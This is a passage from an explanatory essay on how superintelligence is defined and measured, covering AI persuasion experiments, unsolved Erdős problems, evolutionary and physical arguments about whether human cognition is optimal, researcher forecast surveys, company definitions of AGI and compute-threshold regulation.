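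Most of the effect also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The AI's remaining lead of 1.5 points might matter less to a campaign than how many people it could reach. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

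The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers by text. Salespeople, politicians or a person's own friends might do better than debaters, especially face to face. The result bears on generality because the researchers gave written instructions to general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT, rather than using programs built only to persuade. It adds one more task to those that these models do better than experts, but a debater who loses because the model types faster may still have better judgment about which policy to support.

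### Unsolved problems in mathematics

In mathematics, a test can use problems that nobody has solved. The research organisation Epoch AI has a FrontierMath set of 68 open problems associated with Paul Erdős. The set has no human score, but the implied standard is that everyone who tried the problems failed, so even one correct solution goes beyond the human record. This avoids having to recruit a good enough human panel, and no system can score well by only matching people.

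It is still hard to say how far such a solution exceeds human ability, because a problem can be open even if mathematicians are capable of solving it. Some open problems have resisted many attempts by leading specialists, while others may have stayed open because few people worked on them. A solution may also already exist in a forgotten paper, as with many of the Erdős problems that AI tools have helped to settle. Retrieving that solution is useful, but it shows that the problem was already within human ability.

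A system could get an impressive result just by doing more work than a person could. Suppose, with invented figures, that a good mathematician has a 1% chance of solving any one of the 68 problems in a month of work. A system that is no better per month, but can do the equivalent of 100 months of work on each problem, would have about a 63% chance of solving each one and would solve about 43 on average. The same work would take one mathematician about 567 years. By Bostrom's definition, the system would greatly exceed people at the task, but the result wouldn't show that it had better mathematical judgment.

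Sotala expected mathematics to be one of the easier fields for a machine to master. The theorem-proving programs of the time could often identify which steps were valid but not which were worth taking. He thought a system could learn the second skill from a large library of proofs, with little need for experiments in the outside world. Medicine and politics don't offer this advantage, so a high score on the Erdős problems would be weak evidence of how far a machine could exceed people in those fields. Even within mathematics, the score wouldn't measure skill at choosing which problems are worth solving, because people have already chosen them.

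## Evidence from evolution, the brain and physics on whether human cognition is an optimum

Natural selection has been shaping nervous systems for more than half a billion years, so human cognition might already be close to the best possible, in which case no machine could greatly exceed it. Critics who call the human level an arbitrary threshold assume the opposite, that nothing makes human cognition an optimum for machines. They may well be right, but their assumption helps the idea of superintelligence, since a machine can exceed people only if human cognition isn't the best possible.

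Whether human cognition is an optimum depends on what it is for and what the alternatives were. It might be optimal for the lives our ancestors led, for the tasks people care about today, or as a design for machines. Natural selection is direct evidence only about the first. To extend that evidence to today's tasks, we must assume that whatever helped our ancestors leave descendants also makes a good engineer or nurse. To extend it to machines, we must also assume that a machine faces the same constraints as an animal. Both steps require selection to have reached a global optimum, which no change could improve, and not just a local one, which no small change could improve.

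### Why we haven't evolved to be cleverer

Bostrom and his Oxford colleague Anders Sandberg proposed a way to test such assumptions in *The Wisdom of Nature* (2008). For any drug, genetic change or other intervention meant to enhance people, they ask why we haven't already evolved the trait if it would be an improvement. Anyone who can't answer this "evolutionary optimality challenge" should suspect a hidden drawback. Bostrom and Sandberg accept three kinds of answer: our circumstances have changed, we want something other than what selection favoured, or selection couldn't produce the trait.

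The clearest difference is between our goals and what evolution selected for. Selection favoured minds that left descendants, whether or not they were good at mathematics. Bostrom and Sandberg compare this to a mediocre technician who could never design a car but could turn a new BMW into a crude device for collecting rain. The technician can make the car better for this purpose because its designers weren't trying to collect rain.

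Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, argue that modern life rewards abstract reasoning more than our ancestors' lives did. For example, being easily distracted helps a person watch for predators but not check a spreadsheet. They suspect that fairly small changes to the brain could greatly improve our mathematics and literacy, perhaps while weakening our sense of smell or our ability to navigate by landmarks. Nobody has found such changes. The learning ability that people use for algebra was probably also useful for tracking animals and getting on with neighbours, so the abilities that evolution favoured overlap with those that modern life rewards.

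Natural selection can also fail to produce a change that would have helped our ancestors. The appendix easily becomes infected, and before surgery was available this often killed people, so our ancestors would probably have been better off without one. But people with genes for a small appendix get appendicitis more often, so each step towards losing the organ would have been harmful, even if losing it altogether would have helped. An engineer can plan ahead and skip the harmful stages.

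Even when every step helps, selection is slow. Suppose each copy of a new gene variant increases the number of descendants by 0.1%. The ratio of the variant to its rivals then grows by about 0.1% per generation, so the time it takes to go from 0.01% of the gene pool to half is

$$\frac{\ln 9{,}999}{0.001}\approx9{,}200\text{ generations}$$

or about 230,000 years at 25 years per generation. Bostrom and colleagues give the same figure for a recessive mutation, but that would take much longer, because at first almost nobody would have the two copies needed to benefit. Meanwhile, the climate, diseases and competitors kept changing. They conclude that our species has never been perfectly adapted to its environment, so human cognition probably wasn't strictly optimal even for our ancestors.

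### Good performance under biological limits

Some parts of the nervous system work close to a physical limit. A rod cell in the eye can respond to a single photon, and no detector can respond to less light than that. But this limit applies only to seeing faint light. Eagles see finer detail than people by day, and many birds see ultraviolet light, which people cannot. Reasoning also has no obvious equivalent of the single photon.

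The brain also uses little power. It accounts for about 20% of the body's energy use, so in someone who burns 2,000 kilocalories a day, or 97 watts, it runs on about 19 watts. A single high-end AI chip can draw several hundred. The brain would be very hard to beat if the aim were to get the most thought out of 19 watts, but Bostrom's definition of superintelligence sets no limit on power, and a laboratory seeking a cure for a disease may be willing to pay for several megawatts.

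Another argument that human cognition is near an optimum is that improving one ability tends to damage another. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* explains this by treating the brain's capacity as limited, so that a gain for one process must mean a loss for another. According to *Brain stimulation for treatment and enhancement in children*, experiments have found that stimulation that improves performance on one task can worsen it on another. This evidence comes only from laboratory tasks, which may be a poor guide to everyday life. In a related pattern, some studies find that stimulants help people who start with low scores but do little for people who start with high scores, or even worsen their performance.

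We would expect these findings if the brain were dividing a fixed supply of resources well. Suppose two abilities share 100 units of a resource, and each ability's score is the square root of the units it receives. An even split gives each a score of 7.07. Moving 30 units from one to the other raises the first score by 1.87 and lowers the second by 2.60, so the total falls. Small shifts away from the best split barely change the total, but large ones reduce it noticeably.

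But a machine may have a larger budget. If it splits 200 units evenly, it scores 10 on both abilities, which beats the even split of the smaller budget and also the specialist with 80 units, who scores 8.94 on one ability and 4.47 on the other. A trade-off inside the brain therefore means that people can't become better at everything by moving the same resources around, but it doesn't prevent another system from being better at everything.

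The best amount of an ability also depends on what it costs. *A resource-rational theory of set size effects in human visual working memory* explains why people remember several objects less precisely than one by treating memory as a compromise between accuracy and the cost of nerve activity. If the brain codes information more efficiently as a child grows up, each unit of precision costs less, and the best compromise shifts towards using more resources. The theory's suggestion that this happens is speculative, but the logic also applies to machines. For instance, if the error is $a/n$ when a system spends $n$ units of resource, and each unit costs $c$, then the total of error and cost is lowest at

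$$n=\sqrt{a/c}$$

If the resource were a hundred times easier to supply, the best amount would be ten times larger. A memory limit that was optimal for an animal with limited food could therefore be far from optimal for a computer.

### Whether cleverer animals do better

If selection always favoured greater cognitive ability, we would expect cleverer animals to survive longer or have more young. In *How does cognition determine an individual's fitness?*, Madden, Ellis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 45 studies of 26 species that tested animals' cognition and then tracked their survival or reproduction. Of the 211 relationships reported between test performance and these outcomes, more than 70% were not statistically significant. In most of the rest, animals that performed better on the tests also survived or reproduced better.

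The many null results could mean that the animals were near an optimum, where small differences in ability barely affect survival. They could also mean that the studies were too small, or that the tests measured the wrong abilities. The positive results don't prove that the animals were below their optimum either, because good health might make an animal both learn faster and live longer. Madden and colleagues counted significant results instead of combining the sizes of the effects, because they weren't convinced that a formal meta-analysis would be reliable. They call the evidence incomplete and inconclusive, which seems fair.

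Some of the clearest evidence that greater cognitive ability can have disadvantages for an animal comes from breeding experiments. According to *The quick are the dead*, fruit flies bred for better learning had shorter lives and competed less well as larvae. Guppies bred for large brains tended to have fewer young, although they survived better when they lived with predators. The same paper found that wild pheasants that were slow to reverse a learned association lived longer than quick ones. But these disadvantages wouldn't matter to someone who wanted the best possible mathematician and didn't care whether it reproduced.

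### Constraints that machines don't share

A larger human brain would have needed more food, which was often scarce. The brain accounts for about 60% of a newborn's metabolism, so a growing baby competes with its mother for nutrients. The baby's head also has to fit through the birth canal, which can't widen much without making it harder to walk upright. Bostrom and Sandberg note that plentiful food and caesarean sections have relaxed these constraints for people. A computer doesn't face them, and its owner can house it in a building of any size.

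*Plenty of Room Above Us* concludes from such constraints that the human level isn't "a natural plateau for intelligence". That conclusion is slightly hasty, because removing a constraint helps only if it was limiting performance. The correlation between brain size and cognitive ability among people is about 0.4, so size is associated with only about 16% of the variation in ability. Elephants and whales have larger brains than people but not greater scientific ability. How a brain is organised must matter a great deal, and a bigger machine with a worse design could easily perform worse than a person.

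Bostrom and Sandberg also warn against assuming that selection couldn't achieve something just because it couldn't use a particular method. For example, animals were unlikely to evolve silicon chips, but if nerve cells could have provided the same benefit, we would still need to explain why they didn't. The benefit may have required more food than it was worth, or it may be smaller than it looks.

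Signals travel much faster in electronics than in nerves. A nerve signal travelling at 100 metres per second takes a millisecond to cross 10 centimetres. An electronic signal travelling at two-thirds of the speed of light crosses the same distance in about 0.5 nanoseconds, two million times faster. (*Plenty of Room Above Us* gives a ratio of about four million, by comparing nerves that conduct at 75 metres per second with light in a vacuum.) In a millisecond, the electronic signal could travel 200 kilometres, so a machine could be that wide and still pass a signal from one side to the other as quickly as a brain does.

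Nerve cells also need several milliseconds for each step of a calculation, so the brain has time for only about a hundred successive steps in half a second. It compensates by doing many things in parallel. This works well for recognising a face, whose parts it can examine all at once, but less well for long division, where each step needs the result of the previous one.

None of this shows that a faster machine thinks better. A system that uses a bad method will get the wrong answer sooner. Speed also helps less when the possibilities multiply. In chess, a program that checks every move can search only about four moves further ahead if it runs a million times faster. Fast signals don't guarantee fast thought either, because a language model may perform billions of operations to produce one word. Bostrom said in 2009 that an artificial neuron can work a million times faster than a biological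 one, but that better designs and learning methods might matter more, although they are harder to predict.

### The first species to build a civilisation

Bostrom has another argument against treating humans as an optimum. In a passage reproduced in *All quotes from Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, he suggests that we are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", and that we filled that niche because we got there first, not because we were optimally adapted to it.

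The argument depends on civilisation developing much faster than a species evolves. Suppose a species needs an average score of 100 on some scale of ability before it can build a civilisation, and its average rises by 0.01 per generation. If it builds one as soon as it can, its average will be less than 0.01 above the minimum when it starts, and still near 100 when its members begin to wonder how intelligent they are.

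The assumption of small steps seems reasonable. Bostrom and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.0004 per generation for the selection differential on human brain weight during the Pleistocene, meaning the gap between the average parent and the average member of the population. Such a small value suggests very gradual change. But the assumption that civilisation began immediately is doubtful. Our species is at least 200,000 years old and took up farming only about 10,000 years ago. That delay lasted about 7,600 generations, long enough for the imaginary species to rise from 100 to 176 if its ability kept increasing at the same rate. We don't know whether human ability rose during that time, but the delay suggests that civilisation required something besides cleverness, such as a stable climate, a larger population or enough accumulated knowledge.

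"Stupidest possible" is therefore too strong. A less clever species with better hands or a greater willingness to cooperate might also have built a civilisation, and we have only one case to learn from. But Bostrom's argument doesn't require us to be exactly at the minimum, because being the first species with enough ability to build a civilisation is no reason to expect that we have the most ability possible.

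The larger gap in the argument is that it doesn't establish the maximum. If the minimum intelligence for civilisation is 100 and the maximum for any brain is 101, the first species to build a civilisation will be close to both. If the maximum is 1,000, that species will be close only to the minimum. Differences in intelligence among people suggest some room above the average, even if they come mostly from harmful mutations, because a brain with fewer of those mutations would presumably work better than most. But these differences can't show how much room there is, and they don't apply to machines, which may have a different maximum.

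### Bodies, culture and narrow channels

In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), Chollet argued that it is a mistake to discuss how good a brain is in isolation, because a mind works only as part of a particular body, environment and culture. A human brain in an octopus's body at the bottom of the sea would probably not survive for long, because people are born with reflexes and ways of learning that suit a human body. Most of what people can do also depends on what others have already worked out. Someone who grew up without language, books or teachers would have much the same brain as a physicist but would never discover physics.

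If Chollet is right, improving a brain or a program won't automatically improve what it can do, and Bostrom's first-species argument overstates the brain's role. But Chollet's case also counts against human cognition as an optimum. If ability comes largely from culture, it can keep rising while the brain stays the same, so there is no fixed human level for the brain to have perfected. Machines don't have to rebuild that culture, since language models are trained on an enormous amount of what people have written. Text doesn't replace a body, and a model trained on every carpentry manual may still be unable to hang a door, but this limitation matters much less for proving theorems.

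Neil Lawrence's objection, as Genewein and colleagues summarise it, is that people can process far more information than they can exchange with one another, so they have to form rich models of the world and other people, and rely on abstractions to plan and communicate. Lawrence calls the ratio of internal processing to communication the "embodiment factor". Suppose, for illustration, that a brain and a computer each perform $10^{15}$ operations a second, but the brain communicates 10 bits a second and the computer $10^{11}$. The brain's embodiment factor is then $10^{14}$, ten billion times the computer's $10^{4}$.

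A person who wants to warn a friend about a colleague might say "he takes credit for other people's work". This sentence summarizes dozens of incidents and lets the friend predict others. A machine that could send a recording of every incident would have less need for the summary, and might never learn to make it. On this view, the abstractions of a machine without the human limit might be very different from ours or less general, so it could do worse than people at tasks where human abstractions work well.

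Genewein and colleagues reply that models trained on human data seem to pick up human abstractions, at least to some degree, though they think it is unclear whether this is enough. If narrow communication is useful, engineers can also impose it by limiting how much a program stores or making two programs cooperate through short messages, and they can remove the limit when it gets in the way. People can't widen their own channel by a factor of a billion. So Lawrence gives a good reason to expect machines to think differently, but a weaker one to expect that they will always lack something people have.

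### Digital advantages and the limits on any intellect

Genewein and colleagues list several advantages that digital systems have over people, and these advantages grow as computers improve. A digital system can take in, process and store information faster, and it can move to better hardware. Its owner can pause it, back it up, or copy it together with everything it has learned. A second surgeon takes as long to train as the first, but a program that has learned a task can be copied a thousand times with little extra effort. Copies with the same design can also combine what they learn by averaging the changes that training makes to each of them, whereas people have to describe their experience to one another in words.

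Copying a program doesn't make any one copy cleverer, and a thousand identical programs may all make the same mistake. Watching a recording of someone's choices can teach less than making them oneself, because the recording may not show why the person acted or what would have happened otherwise. Analogue computing could in principle use less energy than digital computing, and a digital system has to convert signals whenever it deals with the physical world.

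Genewein and colleagues think that AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least when many systems work together. They expect the limit to come from diminishing returns or from how much computing power people can supply. This seems natural if human intelligence is limited by food, childbirth and the properties of nerve cells, since none of these limits a data centre. It is still a forecast, because further improvements could start to require far more resources just above the human level for reasons unrelated to biology.

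Physics sets limits on every intellect, and the brain is far from some of them. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about $3\times10^{-21}$ joules at body temperature. At that minimum, the brain's 19 watts would be enough to erase about $6\times10^{21}$ bits a second. If the brain has at most $10^{15}$ synapses and each handles one signal a second on average, the brain uses at least six million times the one-bit minimum on every signal. The comparison is rough because a signal may involve many bits, and no known computer comes close to the minimum while working quickly and reliably. But it shows that a brain can be efficient for an animal and still be much less efficient than physics allows.

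Other limits concern time and knowledge. No signal can travel faster than light, so a machine that covered a continent would have to wait for signals from its distant parts. Some problems need more steps than any computer could perform, and some mathematical questions have no general method of solution. An intellect also can't know what it has no way of observing. Even AIXI, which sets the upper bound on the Legg-Hutter score, has to learn from what it observes. These limits apply equally to people, so they restrict how far ahead a machine could get but don't prevent it from overtaking us.

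The most important limit in practice may be that many physical processes don't go faster when thinking does. Suppose developing a drug takes a year of thinking and a five-year trial. A system that thinks a million times faster finishes the thinking in about half a minute but still has to wait for the trial, so the project takes about five years instead of six. The system could save more time by designing a shorter trial, or by replacing part of the trial with a simulation if it knew enough biology to make the simulation accurate. Genewein and colleagues admit that the general limits they list don't easily show whether an ASI could achieve a particular goal, such as curing ageing.

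## What surveys, company statements and laws show about the use of the words

AI researchers' predictions of when machines will surpass people depend heavily on how the question defines the event. The best evidence comes from AI Impacts, which has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences four times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. Some questions asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others about "full automation of labor", which arrives when they can do the same for every occupation. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116.

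These dates are far apart and in the wrong order. If occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than workers can also take over every occupation, so full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks whether the respondents really expect people to build AI that does everything better than humans and then hold off on using it for generations, even while AI does the AI research.

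### A gap of 69 years

The two questions shared most of their wording. In both, the researchers told respondents to ignore advantages that come simply from being human, such as being allowed to sit on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. They put each question to a random subset of the sample (1,714 people answered about tasks and 774 about occupations), so the two groups are unlikely to have held different views to begin with.

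The gap has also appeared in every round of the survey. In the first, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 352 researchers gave a 50% chance of full automation within 122 years. The Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the latest results, which AI Impacts collected in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

| Survey round | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap in years |
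|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The latest round had 1,580 usable responses and a response rate of 10%. According to Portfolio, researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts samples from. That might make all the dates too late or too early, but it wouldn't obviously affect the gap between them.

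Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the answers about tasks and occupations differ, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or they may have answered about adoption despite the instructions. The question about occupations also came just after respondents had estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they expected to be among the last that machines could replace.

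The answers to that last question count somewhat against the explanation based on physical work. Computing and mathematics was the most common category, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, and none of the top five categories was a manual trade. The order of the questions seems a better explanation. Someone who has just thought of a job that will be very hard for machines will probably give a later date for all jobs than someone who reads only the words "every task".

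In the 2023 survey, respondents who considered particular tasks gave a 50% chance that AI could solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. That date, 2050, is three years after the survey's estimate for when AI could do *every* task better than people. The two answers don't strictly conflict, because human workers haven't solved these problems either. But they suggest that people who think about "every task" don't consider the hard ones individually.

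Forecasts also depended on whether respondents were asked for years or probabilities. The survey asked half of them to name the years by which an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, and asked the other half for its chance of happening by three given dates. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% date was 17 years away in the first group's combined answers and 34 years away in the second group's. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the answers before curve-fitting. The median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years among respondents asked for years, but those asked for probabilities gave a median chance of 30% at 20 years. For occupations, the corresponding answers were 70 years and 2%.

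These results make it hard to treat any one date as what experts believe. Adamczewski mentions that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable", but he thinks it is more useful to pool the answers. He treats tasks and occupations as two framings of one question, gives them equal weight and gets a median of 2073. That seems reasonable if the two groups were imagining the same event, but otherwise 2073 is not a forecast of either event.

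His other reason for pooling is that readers pick the date they like. Seven of the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 survey reported at least one of the two dates. Six of those seven gave only the earlier date, which was for tasks, and none gave only the later one.

Careless drafting doesn't explain the gap. Grace says in her FAQ on the survey's methods that the team tested the questions by asking people to talk through what they thought each one meant. She regards the forecasts as rough estimates, but better than leaving policymakers to guess.

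Both questions compare machines with "human workers" without saying which workers, so any confusion about the reference group would affect both dates. The vagueness of "better than humans" therefore doesn't explain the gap between them. The gap is evidence that researchers have no settled expectation about a distant event, and weaker evidence that they have no settled concept of it.

### Forecasts under other definitions

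For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 what share of paid human tasks machines could feasibly do. The median answers were 21.5% at that time, 60% in ten years, a 50% chance of 90% in 25 years, and a 50% chance of 99% in 50 years. Respondents thus expected the rise from 90% to 99% to take as long as the rise from 21.5% to 90%. Bostrom's "virtually all" could mean either 90% or 99%, and the median forecasts for the two are 25 years apart.

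*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey with an unusually specific standard. Machines had to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do each task in 2019. The survey took its tasks from a US government database of occupations and excluded those that law or custom reserves for people. Respondents gave a 50% chance of this by 2060, about 17 years later than the conference attendees' date for 90% of tasks. The samples differed, and the standards were slightly different too, since a machine could feasibly do a job without doing it better than the median worker.

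The 2019 definition requires machines to pass "collectively", so ten thousand specialist programs would meet it even if none of them could do more than one job. AI Impacts' "unaided machines" can also be read this way. Neither survey's definition specifies a single intellect or requires machines to *greatly* exceed people, and both include manual work, which Bostrom's definition leaves out. The surveys therefore don't support quoting 2047 as the year when experts expect superintelligence.

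The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every job that isn't mainly physical. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and put the median date at 2050 if that happens. These answers imply only about a 40% chance of such agreement by 2050 (half of 80%), so that year isn't comparable with AI Impacts' dates, which aren't conditional in this way.

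A question about what a panel will agree on doesn't need a perfect definition, because the panel will settle doubtful cases when they come up. But the forecast is then partly about how people will use the word. Someone who expects the machines by 2040 but thinks experts will keep raising the standard should give a later date. This kind of question is also easy to misread. According to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its early report from the same panel after an error involving this kind of framing.

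Researchers given the same definition of AGI still disagree about whether it already exists. In October 2026, Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, defining AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. According to the Romanian site Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said that AGI already exists and 3.9% said that nobody can build it. The poll defined ASI as a system that considerably exceeds the best human experts in a wide range of intellectual fields, and 5.9%, about six people, thought it already exists.

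Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* takes the answers on AGI as a sign of disagreement over what the term means. That may be right, since "a wide range" and "well-trained" can be interpreted in many ways. But people can also agree on the standard and disagree about whether current systems meet it. The pollsters could have distinguished the two kinds of disagreement by asking each respondent to name a task on which AI still falls short. The lower figure for ASI at least suggests that most respondents distinguish the two terms. Respondents were also more likely to think that ASI would need a fundamental breakthrough (69.6%, compared with 52.4% for AGI).

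### Company definitions

*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) compares AI companies' definitions of AGI. Microsoft says the term often means the point at which AI can match people "at all tasks". OpenAI requires systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", and Google requires AI at least as capable as people at "most cognitive tasks". A system that could do any desk job as well as a person but couldn't lift a box would meet Google's definition but not Microsoft's. It wouldn't meet OpenAI's either, because it would only match people at that work.

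Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers the term "transformative AI". His test is whether an employer would hire an AI agent for a job without knowing that it was an AI, and the threshold is met when AI passes for half of all jobs, weighted by pay. The weighting can change the result. In a town with 90 clerks who earn £30,000 each and ten surgeons who earn £300,000 each, the surgeons receive 53% of all pay, so an AI that could replace only the surgeons would meet the threshold with 10% of the jobs.

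Leaked documents about the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI contain the strangest definition, a threshold of $100 billion in profits. Fletcher and Khan object that it isn't clear how an AI would "generate" the profit. A product that never improved would reach the threshold in ten years if it earned its company $10 billion a year, and a far better system would never reach it if its owner gave it away. The threshold fails as a definition of intelligence, but an accountant can check whether it has been met, which gives it an advantage over all the other definitions as a contract term.

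The parties needed such a term because the agreement denied Microsoft the benefit of any AGI that OpenAI developed. Microsoft therefore stood to gain from a late declaration. Elon Musk has argued in court that OpenAI's GPT-4 was already a form of AGI. Both sides could agree on what GPT-4 can do and still dispute whether it is AGI, because money depends on the answer.

Fletcher and Khan call the companies' definitions "political instruments" that draw attention to certain capabilities and legitimise the companies' business models. They report that the threshold in the contract may reward delay and ambiguity, which supports this charge. The published definitions are weaker evidence, because a company that sells software to offices will naturally think in terms of economically valuable work and may do so honestly. The charge would be much stronger if a company changed its definition just when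 the old one became inconvenient.

Some companies have recently added adjectives to "superintelligence". In July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would build "personal superintelligence", which would know its users well and help them pursue their own goals. That November, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, proposed "humanist superintelligence", which would always serve people, stay within limits and tend to concentrate on particular domains. These adjectives describe whom a system serves and how its makers control it, but do not specify how capable it is, so a "personal" assistant could be no more intelligent than its user.

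Suleyman's preference for particular domains goes further, because it gives up the breadth that the usual definitions require. A system that only diagnosed diseases would be less ambitious and, in Suleyman's view, safer, but calling it a superintelligence would give it the prestige of the general idea. Two companies that both say they are "building superintelligence" may therefore be trying to build different things.

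### Warnings and prohibitions

The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, the most prominent public appeal, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. It describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The phrase "all humans" is stricter than Bostrom's 2014 wording, but "significantly" and "essentially all" are as vague as the corresponding terms in his.

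The lack of an exact definition hardly matters for a warning about superintelligence. One signatory may be thinking of a machine that beats the best individual in every field, and another of one that beats a whole research institute. Both can sign because they agree about the clear cases and object to them.

A law that punishes people for building superintelligence needs a much more precise definition. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill in September 2026 to ban the development of ASI, and that President Trump rejected the idea because he thinks America should lead the AI race. If such a ban used Bostrom's definition, a court would struggle to apply it. For example, the imaginary system with the hundred written tasks qualifies when compared with ordinary adults but not when compared with well-equipped specialists. The prosecution would choose the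 first comparison and the defence the second, and the definition gives a judge no reason to prefer either.

A ban on ASI also has to work before any ASI exists. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the campaign site If Anyone Builds It, says that a country outside the treaty creating even one ASI would be as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange. On that view, testing the finished system would be too late. Before training finishes, inspectors have no performance to compare with a human's, so they have to look at something else, such as the number of chips in a building or the amount of computing a developer plans to use.

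Several governments have regulated AI in this way without mentioning superintelligence. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, or $10^{23}$ if the training data came mainly from biological sequences. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations has capabilities that call for extra duties. These thresholds are amounts of computation, so nobody has to choose a group of people or a list of tasks to compare models against.

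As a rough rule, training takes six operations for each of a model's parameters and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. Training a model with 200 billion parameters therefore takes $9.6\times10^{24}$ operations on 8 trillion tokens and $1.08\times10^{25}$ on 9 trillion. Only the second crosses the European threshold, although the two models would probably be about equally capable. This defect comes with setting a boundary that anyone can calculate, and tax law and speed limits share it.

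A more serious problem is that the amount of computing needed for a given level of ability changes. If a better training method halves it, the second model could be trained with $5.4\times10^{24}$ operations, keep the same abilities and avoid the extra duties. As methods improve, increasingly capable systems fall below a fixed threshold, so regulators have to keep lowering it. They can also set a stricter limit where a small model could do more harm, as Biden did for biological models.

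A regulator can also name a dangerous capability directly, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks without human help. Testers can try this on a copy of a network without knowing how the system compares with people at anything else. But the test comes after training, and a failure may only mean that the testers used the system badly. Opus 4.6, for example, failed an ARC-AGI-3 game that it played well with a hand-built harness. A rule about capabilities therefore has to specify what equipment and how much effort the testers may use, which is also the fourth blank in the definitions of superintelligence.

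The precision a rule needs depends on its consequences for those it covers. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes a June 2026 order that sets up a voluntary pre-release review of "covered frontier models". A developer who thinks its model has been wrongly classified can decline to take part. If the same category determined whether developers went to prison, their lawyers would contest its wording, and the definition would need to be more precise.
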